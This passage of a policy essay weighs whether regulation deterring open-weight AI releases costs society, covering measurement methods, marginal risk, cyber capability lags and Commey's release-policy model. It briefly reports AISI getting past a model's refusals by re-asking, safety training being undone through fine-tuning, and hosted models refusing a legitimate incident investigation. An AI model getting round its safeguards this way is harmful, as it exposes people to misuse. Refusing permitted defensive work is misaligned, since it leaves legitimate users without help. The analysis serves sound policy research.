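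Measurement error is a more practical problem. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per active parameter for each token (a short piece of text). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, so it would cross the threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens. An outsider who knew only that Meta had used between 30 and 50 trillion could not tell whether the model had crossed it.

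Looking for bunching would also miss developers that avoid the act in other ways. A company could train a model of any size and exclude the EU in its license, as Meta did with Llama, or offer only hosted access.

### Comparing places and asking developers

Researchers could detect exclusions from a market by comparing jurisdictions. For each open model, they could record whether the license covers users in the EU and in the UK, where the AI Act doesn't apply. Suppose that before August 2025, licenses for 90% of new models covered the EU and 95% covered the UK, and that afterwards the shares were 78% and 94%. The gap would have grown from 5 percentage points to 16. If nothing else had changed the gap, the act would have reduced EU coverage by 11 points.

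Meta's case shows why that last condition matters. Meta began excluding the EU in 2024, before the AI Act's duties applied, because of data protection law. A researcher who compared only license terms in 2026 could wrongly attribute the exclusion to the AI Act. The comparison would also miss a release that a company canceled everywhere because of European law, since the model would be unavailable in both the EU and the UK.

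Some evidence suggests that the act has not stopped large open releases altogether. Kitson reports that by October 2026 the French company Mistral had released Large 4, an open model with a trillion parameters. If its training exceeded 10^25 operations, Mistral either accepted the full set of duties or successfully argued that they did not apply. But one release can't show how many others the act prevented, and Mistral can't easily leave its home market.

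Better records would help with every method. Commey recommends tracking four dates for each model: when the developer announces it, when it opens hosted access, when it publishes the weights, and when particular groups of users can run it. For Kimi K3, the last two dates could be far apart because Moonshot recommends at least 64 high-end chips to run it. Commey also warns that five chosen cases can't show how common delays are. A researcher studying deterrence would also need the date when the developer first decided to publish, which only the developer knows.

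That makes surveys necessary, even though developers have an interest in the answer. If asked generally whether regulation discourages open releases, developers would mostly repeat the claims in the July letter. It would be better to ask whether the company had planned to publish a specific model, what changed, who objected, and whether internal documents from the time support the account. The 1990s survey of implant suppliers was convincing mainly because the fall in implant patents supported its findings.

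Researchers could also run an experiment within the survey by describing the same hypothetical model to every developer but randomly varying the legal conditions. Some developers would face unlimited liability, others would have a safe harbor, and others would need a license that took 30 days. Differences between the groups' answers would show which rule worried developers most. Developers might answer differently if real money were at stake, so the researchers would have to compare the answers a year later with what the companies had published.

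## When does society lose from a deterred release?

Society loses from a deterred release when the model would have done more good than harm, counting only the effects it would have added to those of existing tools. The loss is largest when the model is useful and well ahead of anything else people can download. It is smaller if a similar model is about to appear anyway, and society gains from the deterrence if the release would have carried enough risk of severe harm. Developers decide whether to release a model largely on the basis of their own profit, which is a poor guide to whether society would benefit.

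### Counting only what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* breaks the assessment of marginal risk into six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. Of the seven misuse studies the paper reviewed, six left at least one step incomplete. These six may still have reached the right conclusions, but they don't show by themselves that open models increase the risk.

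Marginal risk can be low for one misuse and high for another. In 2024 the paper judged it low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and no criminals were known to have succeeded with an open model. It judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

The judgment about software flaws is now out of date. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai. The model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers found an automated attack on Taiwan's government that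 used open-source AI agents.

The benefits of a release, like its risks, should be counted only to the extent that a substitute wouldn't provide them. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its six steps don't weigh the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding a model, so they aren't enough to determine whether a deterred release is a loss. In the opening example, withholding a model left other people $70 million worse off. Suppose an equally good open model appears six months later, and the benefits and the harm both halve every six months. Half of each would have come before the substitute arrived, so the net loss is only $35 million.

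If a regulator judges each release only by the risk it adds to existing tools, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to slowly boiling a frog. For example, ten releases that each raise expected harm by 10% may each look tolerable, but together they multiply it by 2.6. A regulator therefore also needs a fixed limit on total risk. The report adds that better defenses could keep the risk added by each release low even as models improve.

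### How far open models trail closed ones

If a developer chooses not to publish its best model, the lag between open and closed models roughly indicates how long people will wait for equally good open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains the basis for the July 2026 estimate of four to seven months. On 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

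The gap is not closing steadily, though. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, slightly more than the three months or so it estimated in October 2025. The gap also varies by skill. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed both at developing attacks that exploit them.

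An open model can add to the risk even if it isn't the most capable, because it may be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run of the simulated attack cost $85 with two of Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Defenders who want to check a lot of software also benefit from the lower price.

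Society loses little if the law deters the release of an American open model no better than the leading Chinese ones, because that model would add little for either attackers or defenders. A model that matched the best closed models would put both groups several months ahead of what existing open models allow, so the most beneficial releases often also add the most risk.

### Who gets a substitute first?

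Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. State agencies and organized criminals can steal weights, distill a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. Small hospitals and volunteer software maintainers often can't. In Commey's July 2026 mathematical model, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate λS and defenders at a rate λD. The baseline sets these at 0.95 and 0.70 per year, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

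Early access counts for more than late access. With a discount rate ρ of 0.35, access a year from now is worth about 70% as much as access today. Someone who finds a substitute after T years has discounted access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ from then on. Averaging over all the possible waits gives

discounted access = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

For attackers this is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09. For defenders it is 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Immediate publication would give both groups 1/0.35, or about 2.86. Withholding therefore lowers the figure by 0.77 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders, so on this measure alone it favors the attackers, as it does whenever λS is larger than λD.

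Nobody has measured how quickly defenders or attackers find substitutes for the model, and the result reverses if defenders are faster. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 per year and attackers at 0.2. Publishing the model then raises attackers' expected capability a year later by 3.7 times as much as it raises defenders'.

The baseline also often understates how useful controlled access is to defenders. In Commey's model, ordinary defenders get nothing until they find a substitute. This assumption fits a closed program such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which admits only selected organizations, but not a hosted model that any hospital can pay to use on launch day, unless the safeguards block the work the hospital needs.

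Frequent open releases by other developers would make the choice between publication and restriction matter less. Suppose such releases raise the defenders' rate to 2 per year, an average wait of six months, and the attackers' rate to 2.25, keeping the original difference of 0.25. The attackers' advantage under restriction then falls from 0.18 to 0.04, and the access that publication would add falls by about half for both groups.

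### When release becomes preferable

Speed of access is only one part of the comparison. Commey adds casual misuse by people with few resources, who would rarely find a substitute on their own and so gain the most from a public download. Nobody can recall the copies once a model is published, which also counts against release. Benefits such as privacy, competition and protection by many independent defenders count in its favor.

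Suppose publishing a model would bring $100 million more in benefits than controlled access would, while casual misuse and the permanence of the release would cause $60 million in harm. Sophisticated attackers would do another $100 million in harm if they had the capability from the first day. If they can get it only through publication, publication leaves society $60 million worse off. If they already have an equivalent model, withholding this one prevents none of their harm, and publication leaves society $40 million better off.

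The break-even point comes when attackers would get 60% of the discounted access anyway. With θ standing for that share, the threshold rate is

λS* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

which here is 0.525 per year, an average wait of 1.9 years. At Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, attackers would get 73% of the access anyway, so publication comes out $13 million ahead.

A threshold doesn't always exist. If casual misuse cost another $50 million, publication would leave society $10 million worse off even if every sophisticated attacker already had the capability. The common argument that determined attackers will get the technology anyway is therefore incomplete, because it omits casual misusers who would get it only through publication.

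### Four ways to release a model

Commey compares controlled access with three policies that end in publication: giving the model to selected defenders before everyone else, publishing it immediately with safeguards, and publishing it immediately with minimal restrictions. The table gives each policy's score at the baseline and how often it ranked first when Commey varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. The scores are negative because they include harm, and only the differences between them matter.

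| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data, so the table's shares, such as 43.6% for publication with safeguards, are not the probabilities that each option is best. With wider ranges for the inputs, controlled access ranks first in 32.3% of combinations, almost the same as publication with safeguards at 33.4%. With narrower ranges, controlled access ranks first in 7.7%. The ranges behind the table also always give open weights larger benefits than controlled access, so part of the result follows from that assumption.

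Changes in the ranking are more informative than the shares. Controlled access ranked first in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. How quickly attackers found substitutes mattered less. Controlled access ranked first in 25.3% of combinations when they were slowest and in 12.9% when they were fastest.

Delaying a model's release to give defenders time to prepare can be better than releasing it immediately or never releasing it. Suppose a model would bring $100 million in benefits and $90 million in harm if released immediately, for a net benefit of $10 million. A six-month delay would halve the benefits to $50 million, but if defenders used the time to fix flaws and prevented 80% of the harm, the harm would fall to $18 million and the net benefit would rise to $32 million. Compared with immediate release, society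 would then gain $22 million from a law that caused this delay and lose $10 million from a law that prevented the release altogether.

The head start works only if defenders act quickly. In Commey's baseline, a selected defender needs an average of 4.8 months to put protection in place. With the best baseline window, which lasts 1.72 years, the defender has a 72% chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute and before the AI model becomes public. With a two-month window, the chance is only 32%. Commey cautions against treating the longer window as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum in Commey's model.

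Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai helped write, describes how selected security partners tested the model first. Wider hosted access followed, and Z.ai published the weights last. The partner stage was under way in mid-August, and Epoch AI listed GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by mid-October, so the partners' head start was probably about two months at most. The value of that head start depends on how many flaws they fixed in that time.

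### Hugging Face's use of an open model

Open weights can help defenders. For example, after hosted models refused to help analyze the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face ran the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the hosted models' safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face didn't name them.

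The benefit of GLM-5.2's release in this case is how much more the model helped Hugging Face than the next-best option would have. Without GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published only about a month earlier, Hugging Face could have tried an older open model or spent days on the analysis instead of hours. Nobody has tested how well an older model would have done.

Publishing a model was also just one possible remedy. Commey suggests that providers could offer an emergency mode to investigators whose identity they have checked, or that operators of critical systems could keep a private copy of an unpublished model. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, concluded only that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

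Some people who can't get a suitable model through official channels will use unofficial ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that restricting models without offering supervised alternatives moves activity to places where nobody can check it. It cites a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that workers evade bans, but it doesn't show that limits on open weights would make AI use as a whole less safe.

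### The case for withholding weights

Supporters of withholding a model can accept that some defenders would be worse off without it. Their main argument is that little can be done if a release turns out to be a mistake.

Safeguards on published weights are weak. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Most people wouldn't need to do this, since one skilled group can remove the safeguards and republish the model. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

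Commey's ranking depends on the baseline assumption that safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse. With the other inputs unchanged, controlled access ranks above immediate publication with safeguards if that figure falls below about 42%, and above the head start for defenders if it falls below roughly 20%. Nobody has measured how much casual misuse these safeguards prevent once people can download an unrestricted copy.

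Safeguards can also be removed from hosted models. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model through the company's own retraining service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. A provider can respond by closing that service or suspending the account, but a publisher of model weights can't stop people from retraining copies they have already downloaded.

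A more durable safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist later tampering much better and perform as well on unrelated tasks. But users can still supply the missing information. The method is also better suited to guarding against biological weapons than cyberattacks, because a model that never learned how software fails couldn't help defenders either.

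Because an open release cannot be undone, developers who are unsure have a reason to wait. They can still publish the model later, and waiting a few months to learn more loses only part of the benefit, while publishing too early could cause harm for as long as people keep copies. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

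A small chance of disaster can outweigh a release's ordinary benefits. Suppose a release would bring $100 million in benefits and $30 million in everyday harm, and add a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $100 million to the expected harm, so the release leaves society $30 million worse off on average. If the chance were one in 10,000, society would be $60 million better off on average. No existing test can reliably tell which of those two chances applies to a new model.

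The same uncertainty affects Commey's results. Controlled access would rank above immediate publication with safeguards if the baseline cost of permanence nearly doubled, and would rank first if it roughly tripled. If that cost represents a small chance of catastrophe, raising the chance from 1% to 3% would reverse the ranking.

Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. If each of 200 releases had carried a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, there would still have been an 82% chance of seeing none. Later models are also more capable, so even a long safe record would be weak evidence that the next release is safe.

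Withholding a model only postpones the danger if another developer publishes an equally capable one six months later. The delay helps most if people use it to prepare. For a model with strong cyber skills, software makers would have to find and fix flaws and get the updates to users. For one that could help make a pathogen, companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders. If nobody prepares, society gives up six months of the model's benefits and then faces much the same risk.
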